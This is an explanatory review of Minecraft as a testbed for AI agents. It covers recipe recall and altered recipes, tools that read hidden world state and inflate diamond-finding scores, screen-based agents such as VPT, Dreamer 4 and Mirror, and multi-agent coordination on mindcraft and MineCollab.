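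Templates make it easy to produce tasks in bulk. *MineDojo* has 1,581 tasks that a program can score, in four categories: surviving for a set number of days, harvesting materials, climbing the technology tree and fighting. Each template has many variations that differ in landscape, starting inventory or quantity. The diamond competition corresponds to one of these tasks, "obtain 1 diamond".

*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) separates crafting from the rest of the game. It rebuilds the crafting screen as a small program with 634 recipes, in which the agent moves items between numbered slots or smelts them. To make a green bed, for example, the agent smelts a cactus into green dye, puts the dye and a white bed into the crafting grid, and takes out the result. There are no trees to find and no monsters, nobody else touches the inventory, and every action always has the same effect.

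The task generator picks a target item, chooses a recipe for it, then chooses recipes for the ingredients, and so on until it reaches the agent's starting materials. It adds 4, 8 or 16 unneeded items. In 17% of the tasks, it also removes an essential material, and the agent should respond that the task is impossible. A hand-written planner solves every task that can be completed, so Dagan and colleagues can count how many more moves an agent makes than the planner. The planner searches through recipes rather than individual moves, so it occasionally misses a shorter solution.

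A generator like this can produce as many tasks as a researcher wants, but they are less varied than their number suggests because they all draw on the same recipes. Plancraft partly deals with this by including 128 target items in its test set that are absent from the training set.

### What a closed list leaves out

Plancraft can include impossible tasks only because Minecraft's list of recipes is fixed. Once the generator has removed the essential material, there is no substitute for it. It is much harder to say what is impossible in a kitchen, where a cook without butter can often use oil, and one without a rolling pin can use a bottle. Minecraft has a few substitutes, such as planks from different trees, but only those that its designers listed, so a player with bones and no sticks cannot make a pickaxe with a bone handle.

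The list also gives every object a name and a known set of uses. An agent that reads the game's state never has to guess what an object does from its shape, as it might with a gadget in a real drawer. An agent that plays from the screen has to recognise objects, but players have described each kind many times.

Success is equally well defined, since the agent either has the pickaxe or doesn't. Many real requests, such as tidying a room or making a guest comfortable, have vaguer standards. MineDojo includes 1,560 creative tasks like these, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", and checking the inventory can't show whether a house looks haunted. MineDojo therefore scores them with a model trained on YouTube videos to judge how well a short clip matches a description. The model's scores agreed well with human judgments on the tasks where the two were compared, but they are estimates,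 unlike the result of an inventory check.

The last thing Minecraft leaves out is the need to discover rules by experiment. Someone who has just bought an unusual machine or moved to a new laboratory has to learn some of the rules by trying things. A Minecraft player can do this too, but can also look up every recipe.

### What players have written and what models recall

MineDojo's web collection shows how much there is to look up. The videos run for 33 years, and their English transcripts contain 2.2 billion words. The wiki pages include recipes for every craftable object, and the Reddit posts come with 6.6 million comments. All this is useful to an agent, but it threatens the validity of a planning test, because a model could reproduce the table above from memory without working through the steps its arrows show.

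Models do not remember the recipes perfectly. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) asked Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code, for the recipes of 391 items. It got 55% exactly right, and 69% for the 37 items in the progression to better tools. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, on 75 items. It named the right ingredients for 23% of the items, but got both ingredients and quantities right for only 8%.

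The strongest models of 2025 had enough knowledge of Minecraft to play it. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all made a diamond pickaxe, while six open models could not even make a crafting table. The models also had to write working code to control the character, so the open models' failure does not show that they lacked knowledge of the recipes.

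Dagan and colleagues measured the value of recall more cleanly by letting models look up the exact recipe for any item. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, solved 26% of the possible tasks from memory and 67% with the lookup. On the hardest tasks, it went from 2% to 31%. It also became better at recognising impossible tasks, which is hard for a model that isn't sure of the recipe. The lookup also shows where each ingredient goes in the grid, so some of the gain may come from the layout. The model still failed a third of the possible tasks, which must have been difficult for some reason other than a forgotten recipe.

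These results are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that Minecraft planning is only recitation, because a model given every recipe can still combine them badly. Some researchers now routinely give agents the recipes. *BiPACE* (2026), a paper on training agents, uses TextCraft, a text version of crafting whose prompt includes the available recipes and an instruction not to invent others. But supplying the real recipes does not show how the agent would manage without any. To test that, researchers have to make the model's remembered recipes incorrect.

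### False beliefs in the ordinary game

Nottingham and colleagues built DECKARD, an agent that treats the recipes Codex recalls as guesses. Codex writes out all the recipes once, before training begins. DECKARD then tries to obtain a new item whose supposed ingredients it can get. When it obtains a new item, it replaces the guess with what happened. If it keeps failing to obtain the items that Codex's recipes suggest, it explores more widely.

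With the guesses, DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million game steps, compared with 32 million without them. Glass comes from smelting sand, but one guess was that a player could collect it without tools or crafting. The agent eventually discovered this error and corrected the recipe.

To see how much error DECKARD could tolerate, Nottingham and colleagues started with the correct graph and added or deleted arrows at random. Even with many errors in the graph, DECKARD learned to make the stone pickaxe sooner than it did with no graph. The added arrows were mild errors, because each one made the agent bring sand it didn't need, which wastes time but does not prevent crafting. A deleted arrow is more serious, because the agent then arrives without something it needs for crafting.

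### Altered recipes

Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, went further and changed the game's recipes, so that what the model had learned about them from the internet was no longer true. They compared Voyager, which relies heavily on the language model's knowledge, with their own agent, ADAM, which learns by experiment what each action does. Both used GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the average number of steps each agent took to reach a goal, counting only successful runs, with the number of successes out of three in brackets. Each run had a limit of 200 steps.

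| Goal | Voyager, normal recipes | Voyager, altered recipes | ADAM, normal recipes | ADAM, altered recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 8 (3) | 95 (2) | 23 (3) | 28 (3) |
| Stone tool | 10 (3) | 152 (2) | 33 (3) | 52 (3) |
| Iron tool | 27 (3) | never | 53 (3) | 94 (3) |
| Diamond | 113 (2) | never | 68 (3) | 109 (2) |

Yu and Lu replaced the names of ADAM's actions with letters. ADAM performs an action several times and records which items it lost and gained. The language model then suggests which items were necessary. For example, it might suggest that making planks takes logs and a crafting table. ADAM tests this by repeating the action without the table, and when the planks still appear, it removes the table from the recipe. When it repeats the action without logs, it gets no planks, so it keeps logs in the recipe.

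Part of Voyager's large drop may come from the set-up. In the normal game, Voyager receives helpful error messages, such as a notice that it needs seven more iron ingots. Yu and Lu left these messages in place and note that they may not match the altered recipes. Voyager may therefore have been following incorrect messages as well as recipes it remembered from the normal game. ADAM could start an experiment with any items it had already discovered, which an ordinary player in survival mode can't do. The exact numbers are also unreliable, because each goal had only three runs.

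A smaller experiment in the same paper compares models more directly. Yu and Lu trained Llama-2-70B on Minecraft recipes and used it in place of GPT-4 to suggest which items an action needs. With normal recipes, the training raised the number of correct results from 23 to 27 out of 35. With altered recipes, the training didn't help, and the trained model got 15 right while the untrained one got 16. GPT-4 Turbo got all 35 right in both conditions, so a model that knows the usual recipes can evidently still infer new ones from clear records of inputs and outputs. Voyager probably had difficulty because nothing in its design produced such records, not because its model couldn't reason about unfamiliar recipes.

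### Who corrects the mistake

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested whether a language model can correct its own errors about the game when the only feedback is that an attempt failed. They used a text version of the game in which an agent with the right tool gets any material immediately on request. For some items they swapped one ingredient, and for others they changed the action, so that the agent had to "mine" or "smelt" something that players normally craft. The planner was the small Qwen model, which started with its own faulty recipes and three correct human-written plans.

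Their agent, XENON, uses an ordinary program to make the corrections. The program counts how often each action has worked for each item, and drops an action once its failures outnumber its successes by two. When it has dropped "mine", "craft" and "smelt" for the same item, it treats the ingredients as wrong and tries those of similarly named items it has already made. If several such revisions fail, it collects eight of every material that has been useful so far and tries again. When an attempt succeeds, the game shows what was used up, and the program records that as the true recipe.

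The table shows the share of 67 items for which each version of the agent had learned the exact requirements after 3,000 steps. All three versions used XENON's method for choosing actions and differed only in how they corrected ingredients.

| How the agent corrects ingredients | Normal recipes | Altered ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 53% | 13% |
| The language model revises them | 57% | 30% |
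| XENON's program revises them | 97% | 97% |

The language model recovered about a fifth of the gap between no correction and XENON's program. It did worse with altered actions. When the model had to work out for itself which action to use, the score dropped from 93% to 12%, even though the program still corrected the ingredients. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that the model often repeated the same error after being told it had failed.

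This was a small model, but larger ones can behave the same way. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests agents in unfamiliar games, describes an agent built on Claude Opus 5 that tried to combine two high-level gems, failed, and wrote down a rule never to combine such gems. It then treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated the same plan. The paper gives this as an example and does not estimate how common it is.

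XENON's perfect recovery is also partly due to the closed list. There are only three actions to try, and an agent that brings eight of everything is likely to have what it needs. Somebody repairing an unfamiliar machine cannot try every action or bring every part. Even in Minecraft, the method works less well when materials are hard to get. With normal recipes, XENON learned about 90% of the requirements when scripts collected the materials, and about 60% when a trained controller had to collect them by working from the screen. In those runs, the controller never collected more than seven units of gold in one episode, so it could not bring eight of everything.

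### Hiding the names

Instead of changing the rules, researchers can disguise them by renaming items, so that the model does not recognise the game. If "iron ingot" becomes "k", the model has nothing to recall. But the new names can cause problems. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how agents discover tools, first used pronounceable nonsense words such as "mifkand". These led a model to invent a fantasy game, with a "masterglyph" and other objects that did not exist. Random strings of characters were worse, and the model solved none of 40 episodes because it lost track of what it was holding. Single letters worked best. A researcher who had tried only random strings might have concluded that the model could not plan without its prior knowledge.

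*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found only a mild drop in performance when it hid the names in formal descriptions of games. The models received the full rules, so they had less need to remember anything. Random strings also caused less trouble there, perhaps because the models only had to predict what would happen next, not explore. The models struggled most when the names were replaced with ordinary words whose usual meanings conflicted with the rules.

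Altered recipes resemble this last disguise, because "planks" and "furnace" keep their names while the facts about them change. Performance in such experiments therefore drops both because the agent loses useful knowledge and because knowledge that has become false interferes. Altered recipes are a good test of an agent with outdated information, such as one using the manual for last year's machine. Neutral names give a fairer estimate of how an agent would handle something entirely new.

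### Newer models and rules they cannot simply recall

Most of the experiments with altered recipes used models from 2024 and 2025. More recent evidence comes mainly from other games. In *SciGame* (2026), models had to discover scientific laws, some real and some altered. With four observations of each law, nine models averaged 58.6% on one set of real laws, and all scored zero on the altered versions. On another set, the average fell from 21.3% on the real laws to 8.9% on the altered ones. Letting GPT-6 Astra choose its own experiments raised its score on the altered laws in this second set from 9.7% to 16.7%, but doing the same for a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, lowered its score.

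Besides false beliefs, too few observations could also explain these drops. Four observations may be enough to fill in the numbers in a law whose form is already known, but an unfamiliar law may require many more. The low scores with self-chosen experiments are harder to explain this way and suggest that even a strong recent model explores poorly when the world contradicts what it has learned.

Minecraft itself contains rules that models know less well than the recipes. Redstone is the game's equivalent of electrical wiring. A line of redstone dust carries a signal that starts at strength 15 and loses 1 with every block. A repeater restores the signal to full strength but delays it slightly. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build circuits that light a number of lamps in a given pattern. Simple wiring is enough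 for four lamps, but with 64 the signal fades before it reaches them all. The agent then has to add repeaters and, if the lamps must light together, balance the delays.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all levelled off at about 26%. Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents hints about what to investigate, such as "signal flow direction", without revealing the answers. This raised Gemini's success rate to 52.5%. The rate rose to 64.0% with a second agent that ran controlled experiments, repeated each one three times and wrote the findings in a shared notebook. The agents could evidently learn a lot by experiment once they knew what to investigate. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the hints may also have helped simply by prompting the agents to explore.

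The rules of redstone are also on the wiki, and the experimenting agent had a basic version of the wiki. The study therefore mostly tests whether an agent notices and fills gaps in its memory, which is easier than discovering something nobody has written down. *ExplorationBench* (2026) comes closer to real discovery by using invented worlds where the manual and ordinary background knowledge are both wrong about the rules that matter. In some conditions it supplies the complete rules, to separate the difficulty of finding them from the difficulty of using them.

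### People know things beforehand too

Researchers who rely on prior knowledge can reasonably reply that people rarely start a task from nothing either. A cook has eaten bread before baking it, and an electrician has read the manual. MineDojo argues that people learn from the internet as well as from experience, and that learning everything by trial and error would be extremely inefficient in a complex world. DECKARD's twelvefold saving supports this. An agent that couldn't use existing knowledge would be a poor model of a human worker and would probably be useless as an assistant.

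The reply justifies the claim that an agent can use available, correct knowledge to carry out a long sequence of successful actions. Plancraft shows that this is an achievement in its own right, since models with exact recipes still failed many tasks. The reply also holds for much of the research on language. If a player asks for a bed, a human partner who knows the game would go and find some wool without being told. An agent that remembers the recipe can do the same, and a researcher studying how it interprets requests has no reason to take that knowledge away.

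A result from the normal game does not justify the claim that an agent can plan in an unfamiliar domain, or that one design is better than another in general. Voyager made its first wooden tool in about a third of the steps ADAM took in the normal game, but it took more than three times as many steps as ADAM when the recipes were altered. A researcher who had seen only the results from the normal game would have chosen Voyager for quick, simple jobs, which would have been the wrong choice wherever the model's knowledge did not apply.

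The reply also does not establish that people would have coped better than Voyager. Experienced players have habits too, and would presumably waste some time on the old recipes before trying others. Yu and Lu did not test any human players, so nobody can say how much of the drop is specific to language models.

The comparison with human knowledge is also limited because a Minecraft recipe is complete and works every time for anyone who has the ingredients. A cook who has memorised a bread recipe still has to judge when the dough is smooth and the crust is golden, because the right kneading and baking times depend on the flour and the oven.

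## Tools that act and search on the agent's behalf

A plan for a diamond pickaxe includes the step "mine 3 diamonds". Diamond ore is rare and lies deep underground, so a person may dig for a long time before finding any. An agent with ready-made tools can complete the step with a single command, because the tool both finds the ore and digs it up. This makes long tasks practical for a language model, but we can no longer tell from the agent's score whether it could have found the ore itself.

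### One call, step by step

Suppose that a language model controls its character through Mineflayer and decides to get diamonds. It might write this line of JavaScript:

```
await mineBlock(bot, "diamond_ore", 3)
```

The function `mineBlock` is a short helper program that the developers of the agent Voyager wrote in advance, and is not part of Mineflayer. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a study that adds images to Voyager, reprints the instructions given to the model. Under these instructions, the model should collect blocks with `mineBlock` instead of Mineflayer's own `bot.dig`, which must be given the exact block to dig.

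The helper first calls a Mineflayer function, `findBlocks`, to list the diamond ore within 32 blocks of the character. The function searches the loaded state, so its results include ore the character can't see unless the programmer adds a visibility check. Tessl's *world interaction*, a copy of the library's documentation, lists that check as a separate function, `canSeeBlock`.

PrismarineJS also lists ready-made add-ons that collect blocks, choose a suitable tool and plan routes with A* search for the agent. The table shows which steps are left to the language model.

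| Step | What performs it | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to get diamonds | Language model | Inventory, goal and knowledge of the game |
| Write the call | Language model | List of available helpers |
| List nearby diamond ore | `findBlocks` | All loaded blocks within range, hidden or not |
| Choose a target | Block-collecting add-on | Positions on the list |
| Plan a route | Route-planning add-on | Loaded blocks around the character and the ore |
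| Walk, dig and pick up the diamond | Mineflayer and its add-ons | Position and surroundings |
| Decide what to do next | Language model | Messages and errors from the program |

If there is no ore within range, the model still has to search by moving the character elsewhere and trying again. But the search is much easier than a person's. Somebody digging a tunnel one block wide and two high uncovers eight blocks per metre, counting the two they remove and the six exposed in the walls, floor and ceiling. A lookup with a radius of 32 blocks covers about 3,200 new blocks over the same metre (π × 32²), some 400 times as many.

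### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, were among the first to have a language model write such programs for itself. Their agent uses GPT-4 in three roles. GPT-4 proposes tasks that suit the agent's inventory and surroundings, with the aim of discovering as many different things as possible. It also writes a program for each task, which Mineflayer runs. Finally, it checks whether the task is complete and suggests improvements if not.

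The programs often fail at first. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which Minecraft doesn't have, and received the error "No item named acacia_axe". It then changed the program to make a wooden axe from acacia planks. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task. When a program works, Voyager saves it in a library and can use it in later programs.

The table shows how many rounds of prompting the agents needed to reach each level of tool, with the number of successes out of three runs in brackets. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent that Wang and colleagues adapted to Minecraft.

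| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 (3) | 94 (3) | 135 (3) | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 (3) | 9 (3) | 29 (3) | never |
| Voyager | 6 (3) | 11 (3) | 21 (3) | 102 (1) |

The library made little difference before the diamond level, where one success with it and none without it could easily be chance. A second test gives better evidence that the library helps. Starting in a new world with an empty inventory, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, taking 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded twice and took 36 rounds on average.

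These comparisons give some evidence about how to organise an agent, because all the agents worked through Mineflayer. They are weaker evidence about exploration, although the Voyager paper presents Voyager as an agent that explores. The paper does warn against comparing Voyager with agents that play from the screen, because Voyager relied on Mineflayer for control and could not process images. The general design is still in use. For example, mindcraft offers its models 47 tools, and *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents that write short programs for Mineflayer.

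### Learning to play from the screen

Other agents, including Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, play from the screen with the keyboard and mouse. Such an agent has to control every movement, recognise diamond ore in the picture, and drag items around the crafting screen to make the pickaxe. It can't look up where the ore is.

Learning all this from rewards is slow because a Minecraft agent typically gets no feedback until it achieves the final goal (*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Recordings of people help, but videos on the internet don't show which keys the players pressed. For VPT, released in 2022, OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse. OpenAI used these recordings to train a model that infers the actions in a video, ran it on 270,000 hours of YouTube footage, and trained VPT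 to imitate the play in the labeled videos. After 230,000 more hours of practice with rewards, VPT could obtain diamonds.

DreamerV3 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without human data, according to *Embodied Graph* (2026). It learned a world model, which is a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, and practised in the situations the model predicted. It needed only about 1,400 hours in the game itself, but its developers had simplified crafting and made blocks break faster.

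Its successor, Dreamer 4, kept the game's normal controls and never practised in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded play from the VPT project. They wanted a method that might suit robots, because real-world practice can be slow and dangerous for robots. To check the model, they had a person play inside its predicted video. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a small wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model.

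In one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, but got a diamond only 0.7% of the time. Its short memory may be part of the reason. The world model uses only the last 9.6 seconds, so an agent that leaves a cave can soon lose track of which passages it has tried.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, a later agent that set a record for obtaining diamonds without any practice in the game. Mirror uses a video model to predict, from recent frames, what the screen would show next if a skilled player were in control. A second model works out which actions would produce that change. In the record-setting version, the second model learned from recorded play, but it can also learn from Mirror's own practice. If Mirror tries to walk forward but turns left, it learns what turning left looks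 like. Small random changes to its actions help it discover new ones, such as breaking a block.

The table compares results over one-hour games. Gemma 3 is a general model for images and language that Hafner and colleagues trained to play.

| Agent | Training material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VPT without practice in the game | 270,000 hours of video with inferred actions | Sticks in 53% of games |
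| Gemma 3 | Selected parts of the 2,541 hours of recorded play | Iron pickaxe in 11% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Iron pickaxe in 29%, diamond in 0.7% |
| Mirror with recorded actions | About 3,000 hours of recorded play | Diamond in 5.5% |
| Mirror without recorded actions | 2,946 hours of video and 140 hours of its own practice | Iron pickaxe in 15.6%, no diamond |

The diamond rates come from very few successes. Mirror played 128 games, so its 5.5% rate means seven diamonds. Dreamer 4 also obtained about seven, but in 1,000 games, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in rates. Both agents also received a series of subgoals, which helped with planning. Ryu and colleagues wrote their own program to choose Mirror's subgoals because the one for Dreamer 4 was unpublished, and some of the improvement could come from their program.

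It is unclear how well people would do. Hafner and colleagues say that experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, but Ryu and colleagues cite a test in which players had 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe and found diamonds only 15% of the time. Differences in the players' experience may explain the gap.

In *OpenHA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested screen-based agents on more than 800 tasks, including finding trees, crafting and fighting. Their best general agent succeeded in about 30% to 33% of attempts in each category, while VPT succeeded in between 1% and 6%. They also tested an agent that names a target and gives its screen coordinates before acting, as in `Mine(object='oak_log', position=[100, 200])`. The agent can only do this with something it can see, so if the log is off-screen, it may fall back on a general "explore" command.

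These agents do have to search, but when one fails, it is hard to tell whether searching was the problem. An agent that never obtains a diamond may have looked in the wrong places, failed to recognise the ore, or died in a fight. To study search separately, researchers can keep the ready-made tools for moving and digging but prevent those tools from using information about anything the agent has not seen.

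### Closing the gaps

*EviCraft* (November 2026) describes software that acts and searches on an agent's behalf, and identifies three ways that facts about the world can enter an agent system. The software pushes some facts, which means it puts them in the model's input automatically, like the "Nearby blocks" line in Voyager's prompt. Others come from the model's queries, such as "is there any diamond ore nearby?" The rest come through tools such as `mineBlock`, which read the world while they run. Restricting the model's input does not affect what its tools can read.

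The group's software keeps a record of what the agent knows and applies the same rule for updating it in all three places:

Kₜ = U(Kₜ₋₁, ξₜ)

Kₜ is the record at time t, ξₜ is what has just happened, such as a block coming into view, and U is the rule for updating the record. The agent's evidence, E, consists of these records over time, the agent's own condition and inventory, and any pictures it has requested. A system is evidence-closed if the world can influence its decisions only through E. This includes decisions inside tools, such as which block to dig. For two possible worlds, x and x′, and any decision d at time t:

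if E(x) = E(x′) up to time t, then P(d | x) = P(d | x′)

If two worlds have given the agent the same evidence, each choice must be as likely in one as in the other. For example, suppose a diamond is behind either the left or the right wall of a closed room. If an agent inside has no clue which wall it is but always digs on the correct side, it must be getting hidden information.

The group compared two rules for updating the record of blocks. In the perception-grounded condition, a block enters the record only if the character has a clear line of sight to it from within 64 blocks, or has touched or changed it. The block leaves the record if the character does not see it again for 20 seconds. In the loaded-state condition, the record contains everything within about 64 blocks horizontally, from the bottom of the world to the top, as it would for a Mineflayer program.

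The group first checked the software with scripted scenes. In one scene, with diamond ore sealed behind a wall, the collection tool found nothing in the perception-grounded condition but mined the ore in the loaded-state condition. In another, the group moved a sheep behind a wall after the bot had seen it. The perception-grounded tool went to the sheep's old position and failed, while the loaded-state tool went straight to the new one. The perception-grounded condition therefore restores partial observability, in which an agent perceives only part of the world's state and can be wrong about the rest.

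### How much the hidden information was worth

Six language models each controlled the same agent, which had 46 ready-made abilities and written guides to tasks such as mining. Each model played five games per condition in each of ten worlds, for a total of 600 games of the main task, Survival. Each game lasted an hour of game time, and the clock stopped while the model generated its response. Each of 22 milestones had a value, such as 130 for an iron pickaxe, 150 for a diamond and 300 for opening the portal to the game's final area, and the score was the value of the most advanced milestone the agent reached. For each world, the group averaged the five scores in each condition and took the difference between the conditions, then averaged these differences over the ten worlds.

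| Model | Perception-grounded | Loaded state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | 40.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | 10.0 |

The three mid-sized "Flash" models obtained a diamond in 32% to 40% of perception-grounded games, where they had to search, and in 76% to 94% of loaded-state games. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model, obtained one in 72% of perception-grounded games, a lower score than any Flash model had with loaded state. Researchers who compared scores from different software without checking what the tools could read might conclude that the weaker models were better.

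The smallest model gained so little that the difference could be chance. It rarely got far enough to need diamonds, and knowing where they are doesn't help much without an iron pickaxe to mine them.

Lack of time was not the main problem. The typical Flash game had more than 70% of its time left when the agent made an iron pickaxe. Doubling the time raised DeepSeek's diamond rate from 32% to 46%, whereas loaded state raised it to 90% in the normal time.

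The two conditions also differ in range and memory, but the group tested these differences separately and found that almost all the benefit came from seeing through blocks. Letting the perception-grounded agent see through blocks, with nothing else changed, closed 93% of the score gap for DeepSeek and 96% for GLM. With the loaded state limited to a radius of 32 blocks, the range that Voyager's helper uses, DeepSeek kept 98% of its advantage.

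In another test, only the tools could use the loaded state, while the pushed facts and the model's own queries stayed perception-grounded. DeepSeek scored 165.6, recovering 70% of the difference between 139.6 and 176.8, and GLM recovered 98%. These shares are uncertain (DeepSeek's 95% interval is 48% to 92%), but they show that tools can provide most of the benefit even when the model's input contains nothing hidden. DeepSeek called one tunnelling tool 851 times, and 737 of those calls returned the target's position before any digging.

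### Testing the search by itself

The gap in a full game might partly reflect delays at earlier steps. The group therefore divided the game into 11 stages and had DeepSeek attempt each one 30 times per condition, with all the necessary equipment. Five stages required the agent to find something out of sight: iron, diamonds, obsidian (a rock that forms where water meets lava), a fortress or a portal. DeepSeek completed 41 of 150 attempts at these when perception-grounded and 125 with loaded state. In the five stages with nothing hidden to find, such as chopping wood, it completed 148 and 149 of 150 attempts, respectively. DeepSeek did badly in both conditions in the remaining stage, which was mostly fighting.

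In the diamond stage, DeepSeek succeeded in 11 of 30 perception-grounded attempts and in all 30 attempts with loaded state. Thirty human volunteers tried the stage once each, with the same abilities and perception-grounded information as the model, and 22 succeeded. The stage is therefore possible without hidden information, and the model's search could have been better. But the volunteers saw the information as a 3D picture while the model received lists of blocks, so the format may explain some of the gap. All these attempts also took place in one world, whose cave layout could have made the search unusually easy or hard.

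A second task, Discovery, supports the same explanation. The agent had two hours to obtain as many different items as possible. With the smallest model excluded, loaded state increased the number of items that depend on underground or otherwise remote materials by 27% to 93%, and the number that depend on creatures or treasure by 52% to 69%. The number of blocks that players can gather on the surface increased by only 7% to 15%. If loaded state had simply made the software work better, the gains should have been more even across these groups.

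The perception-grounded condition is still much easier than seeing through a camera. The character sees in every direction at once, even in the dark, and always knows what each block is. When the group narrowed DeepSeek's view to a cone of 110 degrees, its diamond rate fell from 32% to 10%. An agent that had to recognise ore in a picture would presumably do worse still.

Most of the experiments also used the same agent design. DeepSeek showed a similar or larger gap in a second, simpler design that called one tool at a time, so the effect does not depend entirely on the first design. But neither design had a growing library of programs like Voyager's, and another agent might search more cleverly. The group could not test Voyager itself because its Mineflayer programs receive the loaded state directly.

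### Rereading older scores

*EviCraft* also reviewed the published code of five earlier agent systems, without running it. Voyager, ADAM and Odyssey all search for targets within 32 blocks, whether or not the targets are visible. MineLand, which simulates many agents together, searches within 48 blocks. MP5, which also uses images, reads a grid that extends only 5 blocks in each direction, or about 1,300 blocks in total. Seeing through rock probably helps MP5 less, but *EviCraft* did not test a range that short.

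Some of these systems were designed to limit what the model itself could see. ADAM removes hidden data from the model's input, and MineLand instructs the model to look up only visible blocks. But in both, the tools still choose targets from the loaded state. In the experiment, this arrangement recovered 70% to 98% of the advantage.

Subtracting this gap from an old score would not correct it, however. Voyager used GPT-4, different helpers and a different measure of progress, and the smallest model's results show that the size of the gap also depends on the agent. We can reasonably conclude that Voyager's diamonds are not evidence that it could have found them without the lookup. There is less doubt about its wooden and stone tools, since loaded state made almost no difference to the corresponding stages.

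Comparisons between agents with the same tools are also safer. For example, when Yu and Lu altered the recipes, Voyager's performance fell much more than ADAM's. Both agents could look up hidden blocks with either set of recipes, and an agent can't learn what to craft from iron just by knowing where the iron is. Their finding about outdated recipes therefore still holds, although each agent would probably have taken more steps to reach a diamond if it had needed to search.

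Access to hidden information is harmless in studies of how a bot understands requests, and it can be realistic, since a warehouse robot might have a database of what is on every shelf. But it threatens validity when researchers treat obtaining a diamond as evidence of exploration. *EviCraft* recommends that benchmarks report what an agent can learn through each of the three routes, so that readers can judge whether this access undermines a result.

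The diamond rates of different kinds of agent are not directly comparable. Mirror, which reached 5.5%, had to recognise everything from the picture and control every movement. The Flash models reached 32% to 40% in the perception-grounded condition, where they received the exact name of each visible block, used scripts to dig and walk, and had unlimited time to think while the game was paused.

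## Dividing work among agents by chat

Ready-made tools make Minecraft a poor test of search, but they suit experiments on teamwork, where trouble with digging or walking would make the results harder to interpret. A researcher can give several agents the same reliable tools, split a job between them and study how they coordinate. The agents usually coordinate by typed chat, which delivers every message exactly as written.

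### Splitting a job

Minecraft keeps an exact count of what each player carries, so a researcher can make sure that no agent has everything it needs. A bookshelf, for example, takes six planks and three books. If one agent starts with the planks and another with the books, neither can make the shelf until one of them hands over its materials. A researcher can also split knowledge by putting the recipe in only one agent's instructions, or split skills by giving only one agent the pickaxe needed to mine stone.

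Splitting recipes or tools between agents does not always force them to cooperate. A model trained on text about Minecraft may have learned a recipe that its instructions leave out. An agent may also not need its partner's tool. In an example task from White and colleagues, two agents have 300 seconds to make a stone pickaxe. One starts with a wooden pickaxe, which can mine the stone, and the other with a wooden axe for chopping wood. But a Minecraft player can chop wood with bare hands, so the first agent could make the stone pickaxe alone.

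### mindcraft and MineCollab

The mindcraft platform gives a language model 47 tools. The model can hand a teammate four logs by writing `!givePlayer("randy", "oak_log", 4)`. With Mineflayer alone, it would have to write code that finds the teammate, walks over, picks out the logs and drops four of them. Other tools report what the agent is carrying or which blocks are nearby, and one lets the model write its own Mineflayer code when no other tool fits. White and colleagues put a lot of work into these tools so that coding errors would not hide differences in how well agents collaborate.

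A conversation manager controls who can talk. An agent opens a conversation with `!startConversation`, which names a partner and contains the first message. Each conversation is limited to two agents, so an agent with three partners has to speak to them one at a time. The manager slows the conversation when one agent is busy with an action and pauses it when both are, which gives them time to do what they have agreed on.

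MineCollab, the set of tasks built on this platform, covers cooking, crafting and construction. In the cooking tasks, the agents must make several dishes together, starting on a farm with animals, crops, a furnace and a chest of harder-to-get ingredients such as milk. In a variant called Hell's Kitchen, each agent has the recipe for a dish that its partner must cook. In the crafting tasks, the agents start with different materials, and sometimes one or more of them cannot look up the plan. In the construction tasks, they follow a blueprint with coordinates, and no agent has all the materials.

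A program scores cooking and crafting tasks by checking the agents' inventories, giving the team 1 if it has made everything and 0 otherwise. For construction, the score is roughly the share of the blueprint that the team has completed. Neither score measures the conversation, so a team that bakes a cake after a confused chat scores as well as one that agreed on a plan in two messages. To learn about communication, a researcher has to vary how much of it a task requires and compare the results.

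### Scores from 2025

White and colleagues tested models that are now well behind the best. The table gives success rates for crafting and cooking, and the average score for construction, as percentages.

| Model | Crafting | Cooking | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47 | 64 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 40 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 36 | 19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the tasks | 28 | 18 | 20 |

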